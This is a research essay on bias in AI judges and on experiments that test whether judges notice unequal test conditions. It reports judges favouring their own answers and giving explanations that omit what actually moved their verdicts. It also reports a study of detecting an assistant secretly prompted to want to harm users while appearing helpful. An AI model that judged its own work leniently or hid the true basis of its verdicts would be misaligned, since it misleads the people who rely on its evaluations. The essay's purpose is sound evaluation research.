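| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Mentions | Shift, stories | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
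| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date on either dataset.

With 100 pairs, the sampling error on a 30-point shift is roughly 5 or 6 points, so the large effects are real, but effects of a few points may be noise. The figures compare one labelling with its reverse, so the shift from an unlabelled verdict could be about half as large.

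Judges also preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as coming from a language model, and preferred either to an unknown source. GPT-4o favoured the human label over the language-model label by 6 points on factual answers and 16 on stories. Labelling one author educated and the other uneducated produced the largest shift, 74 points for Qwen3 on stories. Gender labels moved verdicts by 6 points at most, in no consistent direction. Across all labels, the average shift was about 18 points on factual answers and 23 on stories, where a judge has less to check a preference against.

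Marioriyad and colleagues treat every label as irrelevant, which is a little too strict. A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that can't check a claim has some reason to trust an expert. These reasons don't apply to the stories, because a reader can judge a story without knowing when it was written.

All six judges are now old. The closest repeat on newer models is *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so its choices carried no trace of its writing style. The judges then scored the selections one at a time on a 7-point scale. Each selection was labeled as either the judge's own or another language model's, and half of the labels were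 false.

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and the effect was the same whether or not the label was true. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Compared with its scores for unlabelled selections, Gemini 3.1 Pro added 0.30 points to work labelled as its own and deducted 0.34 from work labelled as another model's. Opus 4.7 only added points and GPT-5.5 only deducted them, so an evaluator couldn't correct every judge's scores by subtracting the same amount.

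Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect when the judges scored research proposals on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Newer judges are therefore still susceptible to this kind of influence, although score changes can't be compared directly with the shifts in GPT-4o's verdicts.

### When the information ought to matter

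A judge that ignored every label would pass these tests perfectly, but it would also leave B at 70 wins in the refund test. Unlike the date on a finished answer, the refund policy affected what B's answers said, so a judge asked which assistant would be better given the same inputs should change its verdict when it learns of the policy.

The label experiments also suggest that a judge told about unequal conditions could change its verdict in the wrong direction. GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as an expert's over those from an unknown source by 18 points, and answers labelled as a human's by 7. If a judge treats "this assistant had the official policy" as a similar mark of authority, it will trust B's answers more and increase an advantage it should be correcting for. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the risk is a good reason not to assume that giving a judge more information makes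 it fairer.

Researchers therefore need to check whether verdicts improve as well as how often they change. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) does this for safety judgements by explaining to the judge any unfamiliar terms in a request, counting how many verdicts flip, and measuring whether the judge's overall performance improves. Information that looks useful may not help. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a model answer but no source text, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, compared with 0.565 when it had neither.

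### What a silent explanation shows

The dates moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points but never appeared in its explanations. An evaluator who read only those explanations would have found comments on the answers and no sign of the dates' influence. If a judge learns that B had the refund policy and its explanation covers only clarity and accuracy, that information may still have affected its verdict, in either direction.

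Mentioning a label doesn't show that it influenced the verdict either. On the factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and the dates in 57%, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points, while swapping the dates moved them by 32. Its explanations would have been a poor guide to which label mattered. Naming an influence also doesn't remove it, much as the judges in Ebadian and colleagues' tests often named a planted flaw and still chose the flawed design.

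The acknowledgement rate counts all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change, so a judge that mentioned the label only when it changed the verdict could still have a low rate. But the judges with rates of zero didn't mention the label even when it changed their verdicts.

Longer reasoning may not reveal any more about what influenced a verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what would happen to the model under evaluation, for example that low scores would lead to its retraining. In one setting, the share of borderline answers that a version of DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Yet a keyword search of its reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of the consequences. The three judges in that test were also older models.

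A judge's explanation can change even when its verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges the same pairs of summaries with true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. They scored the explanations separately from the rankings and report that judges substantially adapted their explanations to the labels. A judge told about unequal conditions might likewise mention fairness in its explanation without changing its verdict.

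### When the judge knows whose answer it is reading

Showing a judge the system prompts and logs will often reveal which model each candidate is, because companies tend to name the assistant in its instructions. If the judge then changes its verdict, it could be responding to the test conditions, the name or both.

In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered the same 420 questions and graded one another from 1 to 10, once with names visible and once with names hidden. Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others', although the grading prompt told the judges to ignore authorship and focus on quality. With names hidden, most models still scored their own answers higher than the other judges did. On a set of questions with known answers, the scores models gave themselves had a correlation of 0.54 with their accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the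 scores their peers gave them.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this self-preference on 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without names. To allow for real differences in quality, the researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

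All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own by 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5's self-preference was only 0.97 places. It ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them highly.

Naming the models made little difference to self-preference. On a subset of 200 questions, it averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names visible, so hiding the names will probably leave most of the effect in place. Judges may be responding to a familiar style, or they may have the same standard for what a good answer contains as the model that wrote it. Their rankings could also be right. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows which judges ranked them best.

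Chae and colleagues got a different result in their unlabelled test. Seven of the ten judges gave their own story ingredients higher scores on average, but this self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that scored almost everything similarly. The two findings are compatible if self-preference depends on features of written prose, because the doctors' questions produced full answers while the story task produced only lists of ready-made sentences.

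Revealing identity also had different effects: the words "your own" raised scores in one study, while real model names slightly reduced self-preference in the other. This may be because a judge has to recognise a name as its own before the name can have the same effect. Self-preference also doesn't fully explain preferences between companies. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that judges' preferences between Gemini's and Claude's answers varied and didn't consistently favour the judge's own family.

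### Telling a judge that somebody had help

In the experiment closest to the refund test, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*) took 150 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and changed only the section in which the authors state how they used AI. Depending on the version, this section reported no AI use; help with writing, code or research; an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments under the authors' review; or an AI that did all the work. Six AI reviewers rated the papers from 0 to 10.

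The table shows how much three of the statements changed the average rating, compared with a statement of no AI use, when the five language models gave only a rating. The sixth reviewer, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text.

| Reviewer | Help with writing | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
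| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Help with writing, code or research had no measurable effect on any reviewer. Only Sonnet, Argon and Jev marked papers down significantly for the agent, while all six did so when AI had done everything. Flash's penalty fell from 4.12 points to 0.51 when it had to write a review before giving its rating, so a penalty can depend heavily on the reply format.

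Even a small penalty could change the outcome. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI review. When only one accepted paper disclosed the agent, Sonnet's 0.19-point penalty raised that paper's chance of rejection by 18 percentage points more than a second review alone would have. A similarly small penalty could reorder candidates with close scores on a leaderboard.

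Leysen and colleagues argue that these penalties are unfair. The reviewers had just read the experiments, and they marked the paper down without checking any code or data. The researchers think that doubt about an AI agent's work should lead a reviewer to examine it more closely, and that a reviewer wouldn't deduct points because a master's student had collected the data. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer can check the work. But a reviewer that sees only the paper can't rule out hidden errors, and if agents make more of them than people do, a lower rating could be reasonable. The experiment doesn't show how much lower, since nobody measured how often such papers are wrong.

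The experiment also can't show whether a judge would allow correctly for a real advantage. The AI help was fictional and the papers were otherwise identical, so there was no advantage to remove and no equal-conditions rating to aim for. The reviewers also rated each paper alone, at low reasoning effort, on a form that asked about the paper, not its authors' ability. Ignoring help with research may be the right response to that form. A judge that also ignored help when comparing two assistants would leave all of B's advantage in the result. No one has yet measured whether instructing the judge to allow for that advantage would bring B down to 48 or well below it.

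## Experiments that would test detection directly

No published experiment seems to have tested AI systems under unequal conditions, shown their outputs to an AI judge and measured whether the judge detected the difference. A December 2026 search of arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, found none, though it would have missed work published only elsewhere. The closest experiment it found addressed a narrower question.

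### The closest existing experiment

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave the small open model Olmo 3 7B various hidden system prompts and tested whether other models could tell from its answers which prompt it had been given. One prompt gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpful, harmless and honest. Olmo answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about getting too much change, in two or three sentences each. Amram discarded every answer that gave the prompt away. A judge saw one answer and two possible system prompts, shown in both orders, and had to pick the prompt Olmo had been given.

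Amram measured success by AUC, the chance that a random answer written under one prompt scores higher than a random answer written under the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Judges had to tell the secretly harmful assistant from one with no special prompt. With scores added up over 30 answers, GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.48, and Olmo, judging its own answers, had an AUC of 0.36. The answers did contain evidence of the difference, because another method reached 0.94. For that method, Amram took the base version of Olmo, from before its training as an assistant, and calculated the probability it assigned to each answer after a description of each assistant.

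Judges did better when a prompt changed the answers more obviously. When Olmo was prompted to love owls, it wrote in the first person in 56% of its answers, compared with 4% without the prompt. Olmo, acting as judge, then separated the two sets of answers perfectly, but GPT-4.1 still did no better than chance.

This task was harder than noticing a refund policy because Amram had removed the obvious traces and both judges were weak by current standards. It was easier in other ways because the judge saw the exact wording of both prompts and could use up to 30 answers. The prompts changed the assistant's personality, not its information or budget, and nobody asked the judge which answer was better.

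A fuller test could reuse parts of Amram's design and add methods that other researchers have tried separately. It could follow the five steps below.

### Step 1: generate the outputs

Two models, X and Y, each answer the same 200 customer questions twice with the refund policy and twice without it. The researcher can pair the resulting 1,600 outputs in four ways.

| | Same model | Different models |
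|---|---|---|
| Equal conditions | Two answers from X, both with the policy or both without | X and Y, both with the policy or both without |
| Unequal conditions | X with the policy, X without | X with the policy and Y without, or the reverse |

Pairs of answers from the same model are the cleanest test, because only the policy and chance can make the answers differ. Pairs from different models are closer to real evaluations, where the judge also has to separate the effect of the policy from other differences between the models. Each model should have the advantage equally often. Otherwise a judge could succeed by always naming the model that writes in more detail.

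The researcher should repeat the test with a difference in framing, such as telling only one model that experts will check its work, and again with a difference in resources, such as giving one model a single attempt and taking the best of ten from the other. A judge that detects missing documents may not detect either of these differences.

An advantage doesn't change every answer, so the researcher also needs to know which ones it changed. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, counted an answer as relying on a hint in the question only if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Open-ended answers always differ somewhat, so the refund test would need several answers per condition and a check on whether key facts, such as the return deadline, had changed.

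Ferreira and colleagues used the correct answer as the hint. A model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer without a hint, so a wrong hint would have been detectable from the answer alone. For the same reason, the refund test shouldn't rely only on policies with a strange clause that no uninformed assistant would mention.

### Step 2: match the pairs on quality

In the first refund test, B had the policy for all 100 questions and the judge preferred its answers on 70. If someone had asked that judge which assistant had help, it could have named the one whose answer it preferred and been right 70% of the time without noticing anything about the conditions.

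A judge could appear to detect unequal conditions by always naming the better answer as the advantaged one. To rule this out, the researcher can sort the unequal pairs by whether the advantaged answer is better, about equal or worse. A judge that always names the better answer will score 100% on the first group, 50% on the second and 0% on the third. People, or models other than the one being tested, should do the sorting.

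Matching of this kind has already changed the conclusions of research on whether judges favour their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined earlier evidence of this bias. Where a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and measured how likely the judge was to choose that instead. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance, because judges often chose poor answers whoever had written them.

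Matched pairs also need to be mixed with pairs that really differ in quality, or a judge that calls everything a tie will look fair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses both kinds. In some pairs, the content is equivalent but one answer displays citations or source titles. In others, both answers are correct but one has better support. The citation pairs would also be useful for testing detection, because a judge might infer from a list of sources that a candidate had extra documents.

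Matching answers by quality could make detection look harder than it usually is, because a policy that didn't improve an answer may also have left few traces in it. Using pairs from different models reduces this problem, since a weak model that was given the policy may write answers as good as those of a strong model that wasn't, and still include the policy's details.

### Step 3: vary what the judge sees

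The judge should see each pair in three versions: one with only the question and outputs, one that adds the candidates' prompts and documents, and one that also adds full logs. The researcher should remove model names, which could affect the verdict by themselves, and clearly label each prompt and log by candidate.

Those marks can greatly affect a model's judgments. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and a review always revealed the problem. Qwen3-next-80b rejected 96% of the correct recommendations when they came with a long account of how the assistant had verified them. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced that rate to 65%.

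Longer accounts also caused more false alarms. Each step up through four levels of detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44 on average. The effect came mainly from three open models, while two Claude Opus models barely changed. A judge that reads full logs might therefore report unequal conditions more often because it has more text to doubt. To check this, the researcher needs pairs tested under equal conditions, with logs as long as those for the unequal pairs.

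A judge can also miss evidence when the text is long. When Kumar and colleagues placed the right source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors their judge found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. An agent's log can be many times longer, so the experiment should also vary how much irrelevant material surrounds the line that shows the difference in conditions.

### Step 4: vary the question

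The first question is the usual one, which answer is better and why, and it tests whether the judge notices unequal conditions without prompting. The second is whether the judge has any concerns about the comparison. The third is whether both candidates worked under the same conditions. The fourth states that one candidate had an advantage and asks which. Each question needs a new session, because a judge that has just answered the third will be looking for inequality in the next pair.

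A second model can score each written reply against a description of the real difference, kept hidden from the judge, much as Ebadian and colleagues did for planted flaws. A reply should count as a full success only if it names the right difference. Chen and colleagues made the same check and found that 98% of justified rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. A rate that high would be much harder to reach here, because the evidence in their study was always on the screen.

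The wording of a prompt can make a judge accept more or fewer answers without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to very difficult questions against the correct answers. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average. The wording of the prompt rarely changed their accuracy, but it did change which mistakes they made. With a detailed prompt, the share of errors that were wrong answers marked correct fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points.

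Using several wordings is therefore safer than using one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models can tell a test from real use, asks 20 closed questions about each conversation and averages the replies into a score. Most of the questions are direct, such as whether the conversation was a test, but a few are indirect, such as whether it seems to have arisen naturally. An indirect question about conditions might be whether either answer contains facts that the customer didn't supply.

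The forced choice is useful because it prevents the judge from defaulting to "the conditions were equal." A judge that usually gives this answer may have noticed more than it reports. When Amram offered six possible system prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred "no prompt" for 91% of the answers, but correcting for this habit revealed little hidden ability.

The researcher should also vary how many answers the judge sees. On number sequences from models given a love of owls or trains, Amram's base-model method had an AUC of 0.62 with one sequence and 0.96 with thirty. Scoring each response alone and adding the scores worked better than putting all the responses in one prompt. That may not hold for a judge that reasons in words, so the test should have the judge assess ten pairs both together and separately.

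### Step 5: compare the verdicts with fair ones

Both models answered every question with and without the policy, so the judge can first use the existing outputs to compare X and Y under equal conditions. It then sees X's answer with the policy beside Y's answer without it, is told that only X had the policy, and predicts which model would do better given the same inputs. Its instructions must state whether to assume that both models have the policy or that neither does.

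The researcher can then calculate the share of the advantage removed, as defined earlier, and how often the judge agrees with the fair verdict on each question. Agreement won't reach 100% even for a perfect judge, because the answers vary from run to run. If two separate fair comparisons agree on 80% of questions, the researcher can expect the judge to agree with the fair verdict on at most 80%.

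Judges' verdicts also vary for reasons other than the criteria the evaluator gave them. Feuer and colleagues asked judges to score five criteria and give an overall verdict. Depending on the judge, the scores left between 26% and about 90% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. Repeating each fair verdict several times would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

A small correction is hard to measure with only 100 questions. In the earlier example, a judge that learned about the policy cut B's wins from 70 to 65 out of 100, which removed 23% of the advantage. If nine verdicts moved away from B and four moved towards it, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about −9% to 55%, even if the other totals are exact. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, it would run from about 13% to 33%.

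### Hit rate, false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion

If the judge labels the test conditions of each pair as equal or unequal, its hit rate is the share of unequal pairs it labels unequal, and its false alarm rate is the share of equal pairs it labels unequal. Both rates are needed, because a judge that labels every pair unequal has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory combines them into two other numbers. It treats the judge as collecting evidence of inequality and raising an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for unequal and equal pairs, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

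d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell equal from unequal pairs. A positive c means it is biased toward calling pairs equal.

A judge with 60% hits and 20% false alarms would have a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.29, since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84. It could partly tell the two kinds of pair apart and would lean towards calling conditions equal.

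How useful this judge is depends on how common unequal conditions are. If one comparison in ten is unequal, then 1,000 comparisons will include 100 unequal ones, with 60 true alarms, and 900 equal ones, with 180 false alarms. Only a quarter of the alarms are true. The table compares this judge with two others that have the same sensitivity but different thresholds.

| Invented judge | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | True alarms if one in ten is unequal |
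|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 33% | 6% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 38% |
| The example | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Suspicious | 85% | 48% | 1.1 | −0.5 | 16% |

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. The judge in the example judges about 78% of these comparisons correctly, while one that always answers "equal" is correct on about 90%. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether models can confirm where a photograph was taken, rejects raw accuracy for this reason. Accuracy can also fall when a judge's ability has not declined. As the accounts in Chen and colleagues' experiment grew more detailed, average accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, but d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The judges had become more suspicious (c moved from −0.94 to −1.58).

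The formulas break down when the rate of hits or false alarms is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials, so that 50 hits out of 50 count as 99%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses this correction.

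The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among equal pairs as among unequal ones. That may be wrong here, because a refund policy changes some answers a lot and others not at all. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes alternatives that use confidence ratings, including AUC, which needs no assumption about the shape of the evidence's distribution. An experiment could collect these ratings by asking the judge how confident it is, but some judges' ratings may carry little information. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-next-80b was almost exactly as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one.

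### A control for any change at all

A judge might raise an alarm because two prompts look different, whether or not the difference matters. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can mislead researchers. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence while leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not strong evidence that gender affects the model's diagnoses.

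Yang and colleagues compare every change they test with a paraphrase that alters about the same number of words. The size has to match because larger edits change more answers. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. They then reran an earlier study's tests of whether gender and writing style affect medical advice. When they compared against matched paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

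Running the same prompt repeatedly isn't enough of a control. In the same data, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the model's random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

The refund test needs a third kind of pair, in which the prompts differ but neither candidate has an advantage. Both candidates have the policy, but one has a reworded version, or one prompt also contains an irrelevant paragraph as long as the policy. Suppose that a judge that sees the prompts flags 60% of unequal pairs, 20% of pairs with identical prompts and 55% of pairs with reworded prompts. Its d′ is 1.1 against the identical prompts but only 0.13 against the reworded ones. It can detect that prompts differ but can barely tell whether the difference gives either candidate an advantage.

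The researcher has to check that the rewording is harmless, since wording alone can change a result. If a model given one version wins about half its comparisons against the same model given the other, the rewording probably gives no advantage.

Tests of correction need the same control. Telling the judge that B had the refund policy may change some verdicts simply because the prompt is longer. Telling it an equally long but irrelevant fact, such as the date B's answers were saved, shows how many verdicts change for that reason. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the judge is allowing for the policy.

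Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could find a real effect. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked whether the patient was male, and two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. A test of judges needs a similarly obvious case, such as an answer that quotes "the policy document I was given" beside one that says it has no access to the policy. If the judge misses that, the question or the reply format is probably at fault. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases can change the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict. A judge that fails to beat the control may therefore still have a slight ability to detect unequal conditions.

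### Order, sample size and baselines

Every pair should appear in both orders. A judge that always names the first answer will then score exactly 50% on the forced-choice question. On the other questions, the researcher can see whether the judge's reports of unequal conditions depend on the order. The two orders test the same pair, so they don't count as two independent trials.

A test needs many trials to show that a judge does slightly better than chance. A forced-choice test needs about 780 independent trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 55% of the time from one that guesses, at the 5% significance level. It needs about 190 if the judge is right 60% of the time and about 50 if it is right 70% of the time. Reusing questions raises these numbers. With ten pairs per question and a correlation of 0.1 between results on the same question, the test needs about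 1,480 trials instead of 780. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by treating the task rather than the individual judgement as the unit of analysis.

A judge's score also needs a baseline, such as a crude rule that picks the longer answer or the one with more exact figures. For detecting unequal information, a better rule would count details that the question didn't supply. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-term conversations, has a judge mark whether each reply states a specific detail about the past that the prompt didn't contain. The judge isn't told what the conditions are, and people agreed with its marks on 90.6% of replies.

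A statistical baseline shows how much evidence the outputs contain. The two-sample tests described earlier could provide one, but an open model allows a stronger test. The researcher can calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer under each of the two real prompts, then choose the prompt that makes the answer more probable. This is the best strategy described earlier. Amram used it as an upper bound, and it always identified which of six system prompts had produced a set of ten answers.

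People, ideally those who run AI evaluations, should answer the same questions about the same pairs. They should have a "not sure" option for the ordinary questions but not for the forced choice. Researchers often skip this comparison between AI judges and people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of studies that used an AI judge checked it against human judgement. If people can't detect the refund policy either, an AI judge's failure is less surprising, but evaluators would still be unprotected against unequal test conditions.

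### Results that would settle the question

The strongest evidence for detection would be a judge that reports unequal conditions without being asked to look for them. Given an ordinary template and pairs of answers from different models, matched in quality, the judge would have to mention the inequality while choosing the better answer, and identify the difference correctly. It would also have to not report inequality for equal pairs or harmless rewordings. The result should hold whichever answer comes first and for several kinds of advantage, including kinds the researcher didn't use while writing the prompts.

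How accurate the judge must be depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If one comparison in ten is unequal and an evaluator wants at least half the alarms to be correct, a judge that detects 60% of unequal comparisons can flag at most 6.7% of equal ones, which requires a d′ of about 1.75. Researchers should set a target like this before they see the results.

If the judge detects unequal conditions only when asked about them directly, its ability is more limited, and evaluators could use it only by adding the question to their templates. If it succeeds only when it sees the prompts, detection would depend on whether the evaluator recorded them. If it succeeds when the advantaged answer is better but fails when that answer is worse, it is judging quality and guessing from that which system had the advantage.

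A chance-level score would show that a judge can't detect unequal conditions only if the test was sensitive enough to reveal that ability. If a judge scores 50% on 780 independent forced-choice trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46.5% to 53.5%, which rules out even a weak ability. With 50 trials, the interval runs from 36% to 64%, which is too wide to rule out much.

If the statistical baseline separates the conditions easily and the judge doesn't, the judge is missing evidence that a better model or prompt might use. If even the best possible statistical method fails, the outputs don't contain evidence of the difference, and only the prompts or logs could reveal it.

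Correction needs a standard separate from the one for detection. The judge would have to remove close to 100% of the advantage, agree with the fair verdict on each question about as often as two fair comparisons agree with each other, and leave its verdicts unchanged on pairs tested under equal conditions. A judge that lowers B from 70 wins to 48, but also takes wins from B when both assistants had the policy, is marking B down whether or not the conditions were equal.

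## How evaluators can control for unequal conditions

Nobody has yet shown that an AI judge reliably notices unequal conditions or allows for them correctly, so evaluators have to control the conditions themselves. They do most of this work before the judge reads an answer.

### Deciding what the scores should compare

The evaluator first writes down the claim, for example "A answers refund questions better than B when both have the policy." *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make scores comparable. The paper covers attack success rates, which measure how often people can trick a model into carrying out harmful requests, but the argument applies to other evaluations too.

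When two systems are compared, each one's score is an estimate of an underlying quantity. Conceptual coherence means the two quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means each score estimates its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would lack conceptual coherence, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that.

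Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a well-cited study of two attack methods. One method generated a single response to each harmful request and succeeded on 31% of requests. The other generated 392, had a scoring model pick the most promising, and succeeded on 89%. But if every response had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 succeeded. To see what repetition alone can do, the researchers sent 160 plain requests to the small model Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attack methods had a reported success rate of 88%, measured with a different judge.

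An evaluator who takes one answer from system A and the best of ten from system B is testing them under unequal conditions. Writing down the claim the comparison is meant to support doesn't fix this, but it does show which differences the evaluator needs to remove.

### Identical, best or as sold?

Researchers disagree about what "equal" should mean. Zhang and colleagues accept either running all models in one specified scaffold or deliberately varying the scaffold and reporting how the results change. Identical setups take little effort, and anyone with the files can check them. The usual objection is that a shared prompt can suit one model better than another.

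Commey (2026) provides good evidence for that objection in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, which tested five versions of a prompt on two small models. Stricter instructions about the output format helped both models extract data. But adding generic rules to the prompt reduced one model's score from 26 out of 30 to 9 out of 30 on a test of answering from retrieved documents. Prompt advice that sounds harmless can therefore put one of the systems being compared at a disadvantage.

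Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should tune the prompt to each model, because companies do this before deploying one. They used software to rewrite the prompts for five models on eight datasets, then compared the models' rankings before and after. Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones) averaged 0.23, which means nearly four in ten pairs of models swapped places. The researchers tuned each prompt only once, so some of the swaps may be due to chance, and the models date from 2024.

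Newer models can also change rank when their prompts change. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor on 559 chess puzzles but overtook both after tuning. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that using the best-performing prompt changed the order of six models on five of seven benchmarks, although o3 Mini stayed first overall.

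Large gaps between models usually remain when the prompt changes. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14% of the distance between the best and worst of 15 models. Models in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, moved by up to seven places. A shared prompt is therefore enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two models with similar scores.

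Outsiders can't easily verify that separately tuned systems received equal effort. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings meaningfully, so a contributor could distort the leaderboard without ill intent.

Evaluators who tune prompts can use software to give every candidate the same number of examples and revisions, as Sadjoli and colleagues did. This helps, but the candidates may still not benefit equally. Their software used GPT-4o to suggest changes, and its advice may suit some models better than others. For one model on one dataset, one of their two tuning methods produced no new prompt.

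Other researchers would test the whole product. Vats and Golev recommend choosing a model and scaffold together, because the scaffold changed tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates differed by only 0 to 8 percentage points. The buyer pays for those tokens. Zhang and colleagues agree that this is the right test for someone deploying an agent, but say it can't show which model is better, because the scaffold may explain the better result. The test also has to run every candidate as a product, whereas Anthropic's even-handedness comparison ran Claude with its product prompt and GPT-5 without one.

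Evaluators can settle much of this dispute by stating what claim they want to test. To compare models, an evaluator with enough resources should run the test twice, once with a shared prompt and once with the same amount of automatic prompt tuning for each model. If the same model wins both times, the choice between the two methods hardly matters. If not, the evaluator should publish both results, since picking one would hide how much the ranking depends on the prompt.

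### Recording the setups and comparing them

The evaluator then holds constant whatever the claim requires to be equal, such as prompts, documents, tools and budgets, and has software save each candidate's full setup. For example, *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running AI judges, saves the exact command, the settings, including any defaults the software filled in, and a hash of each prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one character does. *JudgeArena* also saves a code that confirms whether two runs used the same questions.

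For agents, Zhang and colleagues propose a longer "Harness Card", which also covers what the scaffold keeps in the model's context, when it retries, how it checks answers and which actions need human approval.

In the refund test, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Setting | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (hash) | 7c1e | d094 | Different |
| Documents | None | Refund policy | Different |
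| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 | Same |
| Token limit | 1,000 | 1,000 | Same |
| Temperature | 0.7 | Not recorded | Unknown |

A few lines of ordinary code could produce this table and stop the test before the judge saw an answer. This doesn't require interpreting the policy or estimating whether it helped. The code will also flag intended differences, such as the model's name, so the evaluator should list those in advance. Any other difference, or any missing value, should stop the run until a person has looked at it.

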